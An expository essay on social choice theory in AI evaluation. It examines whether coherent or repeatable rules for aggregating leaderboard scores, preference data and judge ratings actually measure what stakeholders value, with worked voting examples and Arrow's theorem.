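# Whether a consistent rule for combining evaluations measures what stakeholders value

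## Combining evaluations, and the inference in question

An evaluation is a judgment of how good something is, either on its own or compared with an alternative, such as a score out of ten, a ranking, or a vote for one answer over another. Evaluations of the same things often differ, so anyone who needs a single result has to combine them by some rule. Elections do this with ballots, and scientific conferences do it with referees' reports. Social choice theory is the study of such rules. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in the 1950s, when he proved that no rule can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions.

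People who build and test AI systems also have to choose a rule for combining evaluations. They often defend their choice by pointing out that the rule is consistent, meaning that it doesn't contradict itself or that it gives much the same result when someone repeats the exercise. It is less settled whether such consistency is any reason to believe that the combined result tracks what people value.

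### Where AI developers combine evaluations

Leaderboards are the most visible case. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) ranks 22 language models by their average score on five tests, which cover general knowledge, graduate-level reasoning, instruction following, dialogue and competition mathematics. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. Other models had the best score on four of the five tests, but Gemini's high mathematics score raised its average enough to put it first.

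A reward model combines evaluations less openly. Developers show people pairs of AI responses, ask which they prefer, and train a model on the answers to score any response with a single number. That score then guides the training of the AI system. The people making these choices disagree with one another. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that fitting one model to everyone's answers already aggregates preferences, in a form they call "rather intransparent or flawed". The fitting procedure determines the aggregation rule, so developers can use a rule that nobody chose.

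Panels of judges, human or artificial, also combine evaluations. In the HELM leaderboard's dialogue test, three language models from different companies score each response against a checklist, and the response's score is the average of their marks. Xu and colleagues used three judges partly because a judge model can favour models similar to itself, and partly so that a response would still get a score when one judge returned an unreadable answer.

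### Evaluators and stakeholders

An evaluator is anything that supplies an evaluation. It can be a person, a metric such as accuracy, an AI judge, or even a written principle, since Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating ethical principles as the "voters" that rank an AI system's outputs. A profile is the full list of evaluations, one from each evaluator. An aggregation rule is a function that takes a profile and returns one collective ranking, score or judgment.

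The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* stresses that a rule in this sense is only a table that lists a result for every possible profile. Three voters choosing between two options can produce eight profiles, and each profile can lead to a win for either option or a tie, so even this small election has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. Most of them are absurd, but picking one still requires a reason, and consistency is an obvious candidate.

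A stakeholder is a person whose interests or values the result ought to serve. Stakeholders and evaluators can be the same people, as in a club that votes on its own rules, but in AI they mostly aren't. Conitzer and colleagues start from the population that an AI system will affect, then observe that developers have recruited their evaluators through crowdwork and contracting services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Some stakeholders, such as small children, can't easily state preferences and may need someone to speak for them. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) also note in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* that training on human feedback relies on a limited set of evaluators while aiming at alignment with society broadly.

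The gap is even wider on a leaderboard. Xu and colleagues write that evaluation helps outside users work out which model suits their needs, but those users supply none of the five scores. A profile can therefore be complete, with every evaluator having reported, and contain nothing from the people the ranking should help.

### Three rules

The mean adds up the scores and divides by their number. It needs a meaningful scale, because a gap of a given size has to count equally whichever evaluator reports it. The HELM dialogue test is scored from 1 to 10 and the other tests from 0 to 1, so Xu and colleagues rescaled the dialogue scores before averaging. As a result, one point on the original dialogue scale offsets about eleven percentage points of accuracy in mathematics. This trade-off may be sensible, but it follows from where the two scales begin and end, and no user had a say in it.

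Pairwise majority compares the options two at a time and places option A above option B if more evaluators rank A above B than rank B above A. Only the order within each evaluation matters, so a metric in seconds and a metric in percentages can be combined without conversion. The drawback, which Condorcet knew, is that the pairwise results can form a cycle instead of a ranking.

The Borda count also needs only each evaluator's ranking of the options. An option earns one point for every option ranked below it, and the collective ranking orders options by their total points. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, note that this yields the same ranking as the mean win rate, a common leaderboard score that averages how often a model beats the others. Earlier HELM leaderboards used the mean win rate, but Xu and colleagues dropped it because a model's score depended on which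 other models it was compared with, and because tiny differences on one test could invert the ranks.

Majority and Borda avoid the problem of scale by ignoring the size of every gap between scores. A model gets the same credit for a narrow win as for a wide one, and in practice this can decide the outcome.

### A worked example

Gordienko and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. It compares three OpenAI models from 2023 on "Human Aging", one of the 57 subjects in the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. The evaluators are three metrics: accuracy, time per answer, and length of answer, where shorter counts as better. The last column adds the Borda points each model earns from accuracy, time and length, in that order.

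| Model | Accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 85.650 | 0.472 | 1.027 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.408 | 0.406 | 1.000 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.233 | 0.380 | 1.013 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 |

The profile consists of three rankings:

- Accuracy: GPT-4-1106, then GPT-4-0613, then GPT-3.5.
- Speed: GPT-3.5, then GPT-4-0613, then GPT-4-1106.
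- Brevity: GPT-4-0613, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4-1106.

Under pairwise majority, GPT-4-0613 beats GPT-3.5 on two of the three metrics, accuracy and brevity. Both models beat GPT-4-1106 on speed and brevity. The collective ranking is therefore GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5, GPT-4-1106, and the Borda totals of 4, 3 and 2 give the same order. This ranking is coherent, meaning that it is complete and contains no contradiction, but it puts the most accurate model, GPT-4-1106, last.

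This happens because accuracy and speed rank the three models in opposite orders in this profile, so under either rule they cancel out and leave a three-way tie. Brevity breaks the tie, so the collective ranking is the same as the brevity ranking. The differences in brevity are all smaller than 0.03 bytes, on answers about one letter long, which is probably too small for anyone to care about.

Averaging the metrics doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking then depends on whether accuracy is written as a fraction or a percentage. Suppose we flip the signs of time and length, so that higher is better for all three metrics, and take the plain mean. With accuracy as a fraction (0.857, 0.834, 0.762), the order is again GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5, GPT-4-1106. With accuracy as a percentage, the order becomes GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5.

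GPT-4-1106 is the best choice for someone who wants correct answers about ageing, and GPT-3.5 for someone who cares only about speed. Leaving aside the trivial differences in length, a person who trades accuracy against time at a fixed rate would agree with the whole majority ranking only if they would give up somewhere between one and three percentage points of accuracy for each hundredth of a second saved. Someone running an automated service where delays pile up might make that trade, but neither the majority rule nor the Borda count gives any evidence that the ranking's users would.

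Gordienko and colleagues use the result more narrowly, to say that a practitioner who must choose one model can pick GPT-4-0613. That is easier to defend than the whole ranking, since GPT-4-0613 is only about two points less accurate than the most accurate model and a little faster. They also allow an important metric to be counted more than once. If accuracy counts three times, it has three of the five votes, so the combined ranking matches the accuracy ranking, with GPT-4-1106 first. This new ranking is as coherent as the old one. Coherence therefore can't determine how much accuracy should count, and in this example that weight determines which model ranks first.

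### The inference

In this debate, "consistent" can mean coherent or repeatable. A collective result is coherent if it is complete and doesn't contradict itself, like the ranking just described. A rule or a judge is repeatable if a fresh sample of evaluators, or a second run, would produce nearly the same output. Conitzer and colleagues mostly mean coherence when they recommend social choice theory for its "methods for making consistent collective decisions". Berker and colleagues mean repeatability. They propose choosing the rule that gives the most similar rankings when the evaluators are split at random into two groups, and they cite a link between consistency and quality in fields such as peer review.

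None of these papers claims that consistency alone shows a ranking to be good for the people it serves. The vocabulary does invite the thought, though. Gordienko and colleagues, for example, call a ranking "well-behaved" when it is free of cycles and stable as models come and go, and they describe benchmarking under the conditions that secure this as "meaningful". Spelled out, the inference from consistency to value runs as follows:

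1. The aggregation rule is consistent.
2. A consistent rule measures something.
3. What it measures is what the stakeholders value.

Conclusion: the rule's output measures what the stakeholders value.

The conclusion does follow from the premises, so an objector has to reject at least one of them.

Whether a given rule is consistent is the easiest of the three questions to answer. Mathematical proofs can establish which rules always return a coherent ranking and which other desirable properties those rules lack as a result. Researchers can test repeatability experimentally by convening two panels, or running the same judge twice, and comparing the results.

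Consistency alone does not show that a rule measures what stakeholders value. Showing that requires evidence that the rule's output changes when what they value changes. A rule that returns the same fixed ranking whatever the evaluators report is coherent and repeatable, but its output carries no information about what any evaluator thinks. Berker and colleagues mention this case in a footnote, as a constant function with maximal consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an imposed procedure and notes that it satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement to respect unanimous preferences. Berker and colleagues exclude it by admitting only rules that treat all options alike. That restriction is sensible, but it is an additional assumption, needed because consistency does not exclude such a rule.

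Even among rules that do respond to their evaluators, coherence leaves a great deal open. Conitzer and colleagues present a profile of 23 voters and three options, in which:

- 4 voters rank them A, B, C;
- 4 rank them A, C, B;
- 9 rank them B, C, A;
- 4 rank them C, A, B;
- 2 rank them C, B, A.

The Borda count gives C, B, A. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and recounts, gives A, B, C. Ranked pairs, which resolves a circle of majorities by dropping the narrowest one, gives B, C, A. Each option wins under one rule, and all three rankings are coherent. Even if each rule measures something, they can't all be measuring which option would serve these voters best.

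Most of the serious disagreement is about the remaining claim, that the measured quantity is what the stakeholders value. Part of the disagreement is theoretical. Requiring collective judgments to be coherent can conflict with the judgments of individuals, and even flawless preferences may not determine how well off anyone is. The rest is empirical, and the evidence comes from reward models trained on the judgments of people who disagree and from benchmarks that combine unlike metrics. The most direct test is to ask the stakeholders. For the Human Aging ranking, that would mean asking the people who will use the model how many wrong answers they would accept to save a hundredth of a second.

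## Coherence of the combined ranking

A collective ranking is coherent when it is complete and transitive. It is complete if it ranks every pair of options, with ties allowed. It is transitive if, whenever A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, A also ranks at least as high as C. A rule is coherent when it produces such a ranking for every set of evaluations it might have to handle. Anyone can check a list of pairwise verdicts for coherence without seeing the evaluations, which suggests that coherence may have little to do with what the evaluators think.

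### The Condorcet cycle

Pairwise majority can fail to be coherent with only three evaluators and three options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the standard profile:

- Evaluator 1: A, B, C.
- Evaluator 2: B, C, A.
- Evaluator 3: C, A, B.

Evaluators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, evaluators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and evaluators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each evaluator's ranking is coherent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Such cycles also occur in practice. Gordienko and colleagues found them in most MMLU subjects when they searched combinations of three metrics.

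Whichever option the group picks, two of the three evaluators agree that another is better. A knockout contest doesn't help, because the option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result. For example, if A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C, but if B and C meet first, B wins and then loses to A.

Arrow originally required transitivity because he thought collective choice should be rational. The economist James Buchanan objected that this attributes a property of individuals to a group. In the second edition of his book, Arrow argued instead that the outcome shouldn't depend on the path the group takes to reach it. This is a better defence, but it concerns only the procedure. It explains why a chairperson shouldn't be able to fix the result, but gives no reason to think that the option a coherent rule ranks first serves people best.

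Choices remain independent of the path even if transitivity applies only to strict preferences and not to ties. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if Arrow's other conditions stay in place, every rule that meets this weaker requirement has a fixed group of "oligarchs". Any strict preference they all share prevails, and each of them can veto any strict preference that goes against their own.

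### Conditions on how the ranking responds

Other axioms relate the collective ranking to the evaluations. Pareto optimality requires that if every evaluator ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too. Pairwise majority and the Borda count both satisfy it.

Pairwise majority consistency requires that whenever the majority verdicts on all pairs form a ranking, the rule returns that ranking. The Borda count violates this. Suppose three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. The majority verdicts form the ranking A, B, C, but Borda puts B first, with 7 points to A's 6. Whether this counts against Borda is debatable, since every voter places B first or second while two place A last.

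Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the collective order of A and B depend only on how each evaluator orders A and B. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that Borda also violates this condition. One voter ranks A, B, C, D and two rank B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 8 points to 7. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 6 points and A wins, even though every voter still orders A and B as before.

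This axiom concerns two profiles over the same options. Adding or removing an option is a different kind of change, but people have confused the two since Arrow illustrated his condition with a candidate who dies after polling, an example in which nobody's preferences need to change. Gordienko and colleagues treat stability when a model is added to a leaderboard as the benchmark counterpart of independence. They keep it separate from transitivity because a ranking can be free of cycles and still reorder the existing models when a new one is added.

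Another axiom, which Conitzer and colleagues call independence of clones, requires that duplicating an option not reverse the result. In their example, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins a vote on first choices by 48% to 26% to 26%.

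Borda can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose 52 of 100 people prefer the Indian restaurant to the Chinese one, and everyone slightly prefers the Chinese restaurant's upstairs floor to its downstairs floor. The Indian restaurant wins if there are only two options, but if the floors are listed separately, upstairs wins with a Borda total of 148, against 104 for Indian and 48 for downstairs. Conitzer and colleagues consider the problem important for chatbots, because two candidate responses to the same prompt are often nearly identical.

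### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns a fixed set of at least three options and a finite group of at least two evaluators. It states that no aggregation rule can satisfy all five of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every profile of complete and transitive individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the rule returns a complete and transitive ranking for each of those profiles.
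- Pareto optimality, for strict preferences.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Nondictatorship: there is no evaluator whose strict preferences the collective ranking always shares, whatever the others report.

Equivalently, any rule that satisfies the first four conditions has a dictator. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) shows why for three people by checking cases. If nobody reports a tie, then by independence the combined ranking of x and y depends only on who prefers which. Pareto optimality determines that ranking when all three agree, which leaves only the cases where one person disagrees with the other two.

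The rule also has to treat every pair of options alike. Suppose person 1 prefers x to y, the other two people prefer y to x, and the collective ranking puts x above y. Now place z directly below y in everyone's ranking. Everyone prefers y to z, so the collective ranking puts y above z and, by transitivity, x above z. Only person 1 prefers x to z, so person 1 has prevailed again. Repeating the argument extends this power to every pair.

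All that remains is to say which of the three people can prevail alone, so there are eight candidate rules.

- If nobody can prevail alone, the rule is pairwise majority, and the Condorcet profile produces a cycle.
- If at least two people can, call them persons 2 and 3. Let person 1 rank z, y, x, person 2 rank z, x, y, and person 3 rank y, z, x. Person 2 alone prefers x to y and prevails. Person 3 alone prefers y to z and prevails. Everyone prefers z to x, which completes a cycle.
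- If exactly one person can, that person also prevails with any ally, because the remaining opponent can't win alone. That person is a dictator.

Five of the eight candidates produce a cycle on some profile, and the three survivors are dictatorships.

Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, handles groups of any finite size by looking for a pivotal voter. The proof starts with every voter ranking option b last, so b is also last in the collective ranking. The voters then move b to the top one at a time, and at some voter's move, b goes from the bottom of the collective ranking straight to the top. If b stopped in the middle, with some a at least as high as b and b at least as high as some c, every voter could move c above a without changing any comparison with b. Transitivity would then keep a at least as high as c in the collective ranking, contradicting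 the voters' unanimous preference for c.

Suppose the pivotal voter ranks a above b and b above c, while the others keep b at the top or bottom as before and order a and c however they like. Every voter then orders a and b as they did just before the jump, so a ranks above b collectively. Every voter also orders b and c as they did just after the jump, so b ranks above c collectively. By transitivity, a ranks above c, however the other voters order that pair. Repeating the argument with another option in b's place shows that the same voter also decides the pairs that include b.

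The dictatorship result requires a finite group, since Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, notes that with infinitely many evaluators the other conditions need not produce an individual dictator. This exception is of little use in practice because real panels are finite.

In both proofs, transitivity extends one person's power over one pair of options to other pairs. So requiring both coherence and independence can make a rule less responsive to most of the people whose evaluations it combines. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson from the theorem, which is to weaken independence by letting preferences about other options affect the order of A and B.

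Collecting richer evaluations is another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. If people grade options from "terrible" to "excellent", ranking the options by their median grade satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions, at least for an odd number of graders. But the graders need to mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their thresholds for each grade can differ widely, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result applies.

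### Restricting the profiles

Arrow's theorem assumes the rule must handle every possible profile, but it may not need to handle profiles that can't arise. Duncan Black found the best-known restriction, single-peaked preferences, in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be arranged along a line so that each evaluator has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side.

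The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears choosing the temperature of their porridge:

- Papa: hot, warm, cold.
- Mama: cold, warm, hot.
- Baby: warm, hot, cold.

Each bear's preferences have a single peak along the line from cold to hot. Mama and Baby prefer warm to hot, and Papa and Baby prefer both warm and hot to cold. The majority ranking is therefore warm, hot, cold.

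Black proved that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, pairwise majority always produces a ranking, with the median voter's favourite, here Baby, at the top. That favourite beats any rival because the median voter and everyone whose peak lies on the opposite side of it from the rival prefer it, and together they form a majority.

*Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau 2025) leaves it as an exercise to check that no arrangement of the options makes the Condorcet profile single-peaked. With three options, single-peakedness means nobody ranks the middle option last. In the Condorcet profile, every option is last for someone, so none can be the middle one.

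With an even number of voters, majority voting can produce an intransitive result even when preferences are single-peaked. For example, if one voter ranks C, A, B and the other B, C, A, their preferences are single-peaked along the line B, C, A. Majority voting ties A with B and B with C, so transitivity would require A and C to tie, but both voters prefer C to A.

The Human Aging comparison from the previous section is also single-peaked when the models are ordered GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5. Accuracy peaks at one end, speed at the other, and brevity in the middle. Brevity is therefore the median voter, which is why the majority ranking matches the brevity ranking. Black's condition guarantees a coherent result in this case, but the result follows the metric there is least reason to care about. Single-peakedness depends only on how the evaluations line up, so it doesn't show whether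 the median evaluation reflects what stakeholders value.

### Coherent rules that ignore people

The constant rule from the previous section is coherent, and Pareto optimality is the only one of Arrow's conditions that excludes it. A rule that always returns the ranking A, B, C puts A first even if everyone ranks B above A.

A dictatorship copies one evaluator's ranking and ignores the rest, so the combined ranking is as coherent as that evaluator's. The rule satisfies independence and Pareto optimality, the latter because any preference that everyone shares is also the dictator's. Nondictatorship excludes it, and so does anonymity, a stronger axiom that requires the result to stay the same when two evaluators swap rankings.

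*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Without Unanimity (2009)* covers rules that satisfy transitivity and independence but need not satisfy Pareto optimality. With three options and no ties, if the votes can produce either order for each pair, the rule must copy one voter's ranking or reverse it. A reverse dictatorship is coherent, and its output changes whenever that voter's ranking does, but it always puts the options in the opposite order from the one the voter prefers.

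The table compares these rules with pairwise majority and Borda, for at least three evaluators and three options.

| Rule | Always coherent | Pareto optimality | Independence | No dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ranking | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reverse dictatorship | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pairwise majority | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Borda count | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

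Judged on coherence alone, a rule that reverses one person's wishes passes and majority voting fails.

However, excluding dictators isn't always an improvement. Arrow's definition of a dictator requires only that the person's strict preferences always match the collective ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a three-person committee that votes by majority, where a conformist named Zelig always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. Zelig counts as a dictator because he is always in the majority, even though he influences nobody.

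When the evaluators are metrics, a real dictatorship may be the right rule. Counting accuracy three times and speed and brevity once each makes accuracy a dictator, which suits users who only want correct answers. Conitzer and colleagues likewise question whether anonymity should always hold for AI feedback, because some evaluators may be more experienced than others.

### The argument from underdetermination

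The constant rule and dictatorships are easy targets. A stronger objection to inferring value from coherence uses only rules that people seriously recommend, applied to Conitzer and colleagues' profile of 23 voters from the previous section. It runs as follows:

1. The Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs each return a coherent ranking for every profile, once someone has fixed a way to break ties.
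2. On this profile, each of the three rules puts a different option first.
3. If the stakeholders' values put the three options in a definite order, at most one of these rankings matches it.
4. So at least two coherent rules miss the target on this profile.
5. A property that all three rules share can't show which of them, if any, hits the target.

Conclusion: coherence can't show which rule measures what the stakeholders value.

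The three rules each choose a different winner. Majorities prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. Ranked pairs discards the majority result for A over B and produces the ranking B, C, A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has 6 first places against 9 for B and 8 for A, and A then wins the final round by 12 to 11. Borda gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20.

Premise 3 is the easiest to dispute, because there may be no fact about which option the group values most when majorities form a cycle. But in that case each rule produces a ranking that matches no real order in the group's values, so disputing the premise does little to defend the claim that the ranking measures something.

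This contest may be unusually close, and sensible rules often agree, but their agreement isn't evidence that they measure what stakeholders value. In the Human Aging example, pairwise majority and Borda agreed, and both followed a trivial difference in length.

Adding more axioms helps only a little here. Pareto optimality doesn't apply because no preference in this profile is unanimous, and pairwise majority consistency doesn't apply because the majorities form a cycle. All three rules satisfy anonymity and violate independence, so neither axiom distinguishes them. Robustness to duplicated options counts against Borda, which Conitzer and colleagues say violates it badly, but the other two rules still produce different winners.

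Information about how much is at stake for each voter would settle the matter. Suppose the voters are themselves the stakeholders, a last choice is worth nothing to any of them, and a first choice is worth the same to everyone. Then C has the highest total value if a second choice is worth more than three-sevenths of a first choice, and B does if it is worth less. A never has the highest total under these assumptions, because B has more first places and more second places than A. But A could have the highest total if its supporters had far more at stake than everyone else. The 23 rankings are compatible with all of these possibilities.

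Berker and colleagues likewise see no clear way to choose among the rules in advance, and they allow that different settings may call for different ones. One statistical approach assumes that a true ranking exists and that evaluators report it with errors, then chooses the ranking under which their reports are most likely. This connects the rule to a target, the true ranking, but someone has to justify the assumed pattern of errors, and Berker and colleagues note that many attractive voting rules don't correspond to any such pattern.

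A developer can also compare the candidates against evidence from outside the profile. *LLMs Judge Themselves (2025)* describes a system in which language models evaluate one another's answers and a rule combines their rankings. The researchers compared several rules, including Borda and the Kemeny–Young method, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the evaluators. The other rules also return coherent rankings, so the researchers used human rankings to choose between them, and adopted Kemeny–Young because its results agreed with those rankings best and most stably.

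### What axioms can show

The best case for axioms is that they exclude rules no stakeholder should accept. For three people with strict rankings of three options, D'Antoni counts more than 10¹⁶⁸ coherent rules. Most of them bear no sensible relation to what the three people want, and requiring Pareto optimality excludes a great many. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to whole AI systems in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They model a deployed system as a function from people's preferences to behaviour, then use axioms to judge how well it responds to those preferences.

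Pareto optimality also bears directly on whether a rule tracks what stakeholders value. If every stakeholder values A above B, an aggregate meant to represent their values should rank A above B. This holds without comparing the strength of different people's preferences. A rule that ranks B above A misrepresents the stakeholders on that pair, which is strong evidence against the rule.

Robustness to duplicates supports a similar inference. Listing two floors of a restaurant separately changes nothing that diners care about, so if it changes which restaurant ranks first, the ranking must depend on how someone drew up the list.

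Independence is harder to defend in these terms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks on how little anyone has said to justify it. In the American presidential election of 2000, it would have required the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush not to depend on how voters ranked Ralph Nader, even though he was on the ballot and his place in their rankings might have revealed something about how they saw the other two. One argument for independence is that rules that violate it encourage strategic voting. This matters for tracking because misreported preferences are poor evidence of values, but it is an argument about incentives. For three people, adding independence to Pareto optimality also reduces D'Antoni's 10¹⁶⁸ rules to the three dictatorships, so a set of individually reasonable axioms can exclude every acceptable rule.

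Even Pareto optimality is only limited evidence that a rule measures what stakeholders value. It constrains the rule only on pairs of options that everyone ranks the same way, and people mostly need aggregation where they disagree. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that even unanimous preferences shouldn't always prevail, since rights or people's motives may matter too.

Whether a consistent rule measures what stakeholders value also depends on which evaluations it combines. The mean on the HELM leaderboard satisfies Pareto optimality over its five tests, so a model that beats another on all five also ranks above it. A user who cares most about cost or privacy could still reasonably prefer the lower-ranked model, because none of the tests measures either.

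## Repeatability and agreement among judges

Checking repeatability, unlike checking coherence, requires comparing the original output with another from fresh evaluators or a second run. The machine learning conference NeurIPS tested its refereeing this way in 2014 and 2021. Berker and colleagues report that the two panels disagreed on more than half of the accepted papers.

Repeatability can mean that an aggregation rule gives consistent results when it combines evaluations from different samples of people, that a judge gives the same score when it evaluates the same answer twice, or that several judges agree with one another. One of these doesn't guarantee another. For example, a judge that gives every answer seven out of ten is perfectly consistent, but it never agrees with a judge that gives every answer four.

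### Choosing the most repeatable rule

Berker and colleagues call their method of choosing the most repeatable rule Aggregation by Consistency. Most elections and reviews happen only once, so the method simulates a repetition by dividing the evaluators:

1. List the candidate rules that would be acceptable.
2. Assign each evaluator at random to one of two groups.
3. Apply each candidate rule to the two groups separately, which gives two rankings per rule.
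4. Measure how much each rule's two rankings disagree.
5. Average the disagreement over many random splits, and choose the rule with the lowest average.

Berker and colleagues measure disagreement with the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of options that the two rankings place in opposite orders. They add half a point for each pair tied in either ranking. Without this penalty, a rule that ranked all options equally would always have a distance of zero, the best possible score.

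One of their examples, here with 300 voters, compares plurality, which ranks options by most first places, with veto, which ranks them by fewest last places. A hundred voters rank the options A, B, C, another hundred rank them A, C, B, and the rest rank them B, C, A. A, B and C have 200, 100 and 0 first places, so plurality almost certainly returns A, B, C for both halves of a random split. Each option has exactly 100 last places, so whichever of two options has fewer in one half must have more in the other, and veto reverses or ties every pair. Veto's average disagreement between halves is close to the maximum of three, while plurality's is close to zero. The method therefore picks plurality, which is sensible here because the totals of last places don't distinguish the options.

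### What the experiments found

Berker and colleagues first tested the method on simulated voters, where they knew the true ranking. They used two standard models of how voters err. In the Mallows model, each voter's ranking is a noisy copy of the true one, and rankings further from the truth are less likely. In the Plackett–Luce model, each option has a strength, and voters fill their rankings from the top, choosing stronger options more often. Each simulated profile had 100 voters and 100 options, and each voter ranked ten options.

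The rules that gave the most consistent rankings also came closest to the true ranking. Under each model, the rule that statistical theory recommends for that model did best on both measures, so Aggregation by Consistency would have selected it without any information about how the evaluators erred. This is good evidence that repeatability tracks accuracy when evaluators make independent errors around a common truth. The simulations don't include evaluators who all err in the same direction.

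The real data had no true ranking to compare against, so the experiments could only measure repeatability. One dataset contains six to eight reviewers' scores for each of 119 proposals to use a telescope. Berker and colleagues split each proposal's scores in half 1,000 times and compared the two resulting rankings each time, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means reversed.

| Rule for combining scores | Average disagreement |
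|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.364 |
| Geometric mean | 0.369 |
| Median | 0.371 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest score | 0.371 |
| Highest score | 0.409 |
| Lowest score | 0.444 |

Two unrelated rankings would score about 0.5, so even the mean was closer to chance than to perfect agreement, although each half had only three or four scores per proposal. Choosing among the top four rules made little difference.

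Berker and colleagues treat the result as a reason not to rank by highest score, which resembles the common practice of favouring a proposal that one reviewer loves. But an observatory might follow that practice because it would rather fund a few breakthroughs than many safe projects. Splitting the scores shows how much extra arbitrariness the practice brings, but not whether the breakthroughs are worth it, because that depends on what the observatory wants.

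The same issue arises with rankings of over 1,600 proposals for ALMA, a large radio telescope in Chile. Other researchers had considered dropping each proposal's best and worst rank before applying the Borda count, to guard against outlying reviews. Berker and colleagues found that this made the result less repeatable. That is a drawback, but the test didn't measure how much dropping those ranks protects against a reviewer whose judgment is badly off.

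Berker and colleagues entered the method in a 2024 competition that scored voting rules partly by the total utility they gave to simulated voters. Although it wasn't tuned for the competition's utility function, it achieved 99.71% of the utility of a rival designed to maximise that function. This suggests that choosing a rule for repeatability needn't reduce welfare much, at least when all the rules being considered are reasonable.

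### Bias and variance

Berker and colleagues motivate their method partly by an analogy with statistics. Suppose an estimator produces a number X from one sample and X′ from another, independent sample. The average squared gap between them is exactly twice the estimator's variance:

E[(X − X′)²] = 2 Var(X)

So the estimator that agrees best with itself across samples is the one with the lowest variance. Among unbiased estimators, meaning those that are right on average, it is also the most accurate. The restriction to unbiased estimators matters because the average squared error has two parts:

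error = bias² + variance

A comparison of two rules that each estimate some quantity shows what can go wrong without it.

| | Bias | Variance | Average squared gap between two runs | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Rule 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Rule 2 is perfectly repeatable, so it scores higher on a test of repeatability, but its error is more than twice Rule 1's. If its bias were below 2, it would be the better rule, so accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance can be worthwhile. However, differences between runs show only the variance, not the bias. With four times as many independent evaluators, Rule 1's variance would typically fall to 1, while Rule 2's error would stay at 9.

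In the analogy, anonymity and neutrality take the place of unbiasedness. Neutrality requires a rule to treat all options alike. These requirements exclude constant rules, but not a reversed Borda count, which puts the option with the fewest points first. It is exactly as consistent as the ordinary Borda count, because reversing two rankings leaves the distance between them unchanged. Aggregation by Consistency would score the two rules as equally good.

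Nobody would include the upside-down rule among the candidate rules, and a requirement to respect unanimous preferences would exclude it. Berker and colleagues prove that if every candidate rule meets that requirement, so does the overall procedure. But this protection comes from whoever chose the candidate rules, and repeatability adds nothing to it.

Trouble can also arise when every candidate is a familiar rule. Berker and colleagues construct a profile to show that their method can penalise an option for gaining support. With 1,000 voters, it looks like this:

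- 100 voters rank A, B, C, D.
- 200 rank D, C, A, B.
- 100 rank B, A, C, D.
- 300 rank C, A, B, D.
- 300 rank D, B, A, C.

If the method must choose between plurality and veto, it chooses veto, because A and B have equal numbers of first places and plurality can't order them reliably. The result is A, B, C, D. Now suppose the first group and half of the second move B up one place, above A. Veto can no longer separate A from B but plurality can, so the method switches to plurality. The result becomes D, C, B, A. B has fallen from second to third despite gaining support, and D has gone from last to first although nobody changed their mind about it.

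The same change moves B from last to first under Borda. Adding Borda to the candidate rules wouldn't alter the outcome, though, because C and D have equal Borda totals, so Borda can't order that pair reliably. Berker and colleagues prove that another symmetry property they want makes some such reversals unavoidable. In nearly all their tests with ten or more options, reversals occurred less than 5% of the time.

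They would reply to the worry about bias that there may be no true ranking for the results to deviate from. They doubt that one exists where people legitimately disagree, as in AI alignment, and they present it as a strength that their method doesn't assume one. Even without a true ranking, repeatability matters because it is unfair for a researcher's funding to depend on which referees happened to be available, and a repeatable rule reduces that luck.

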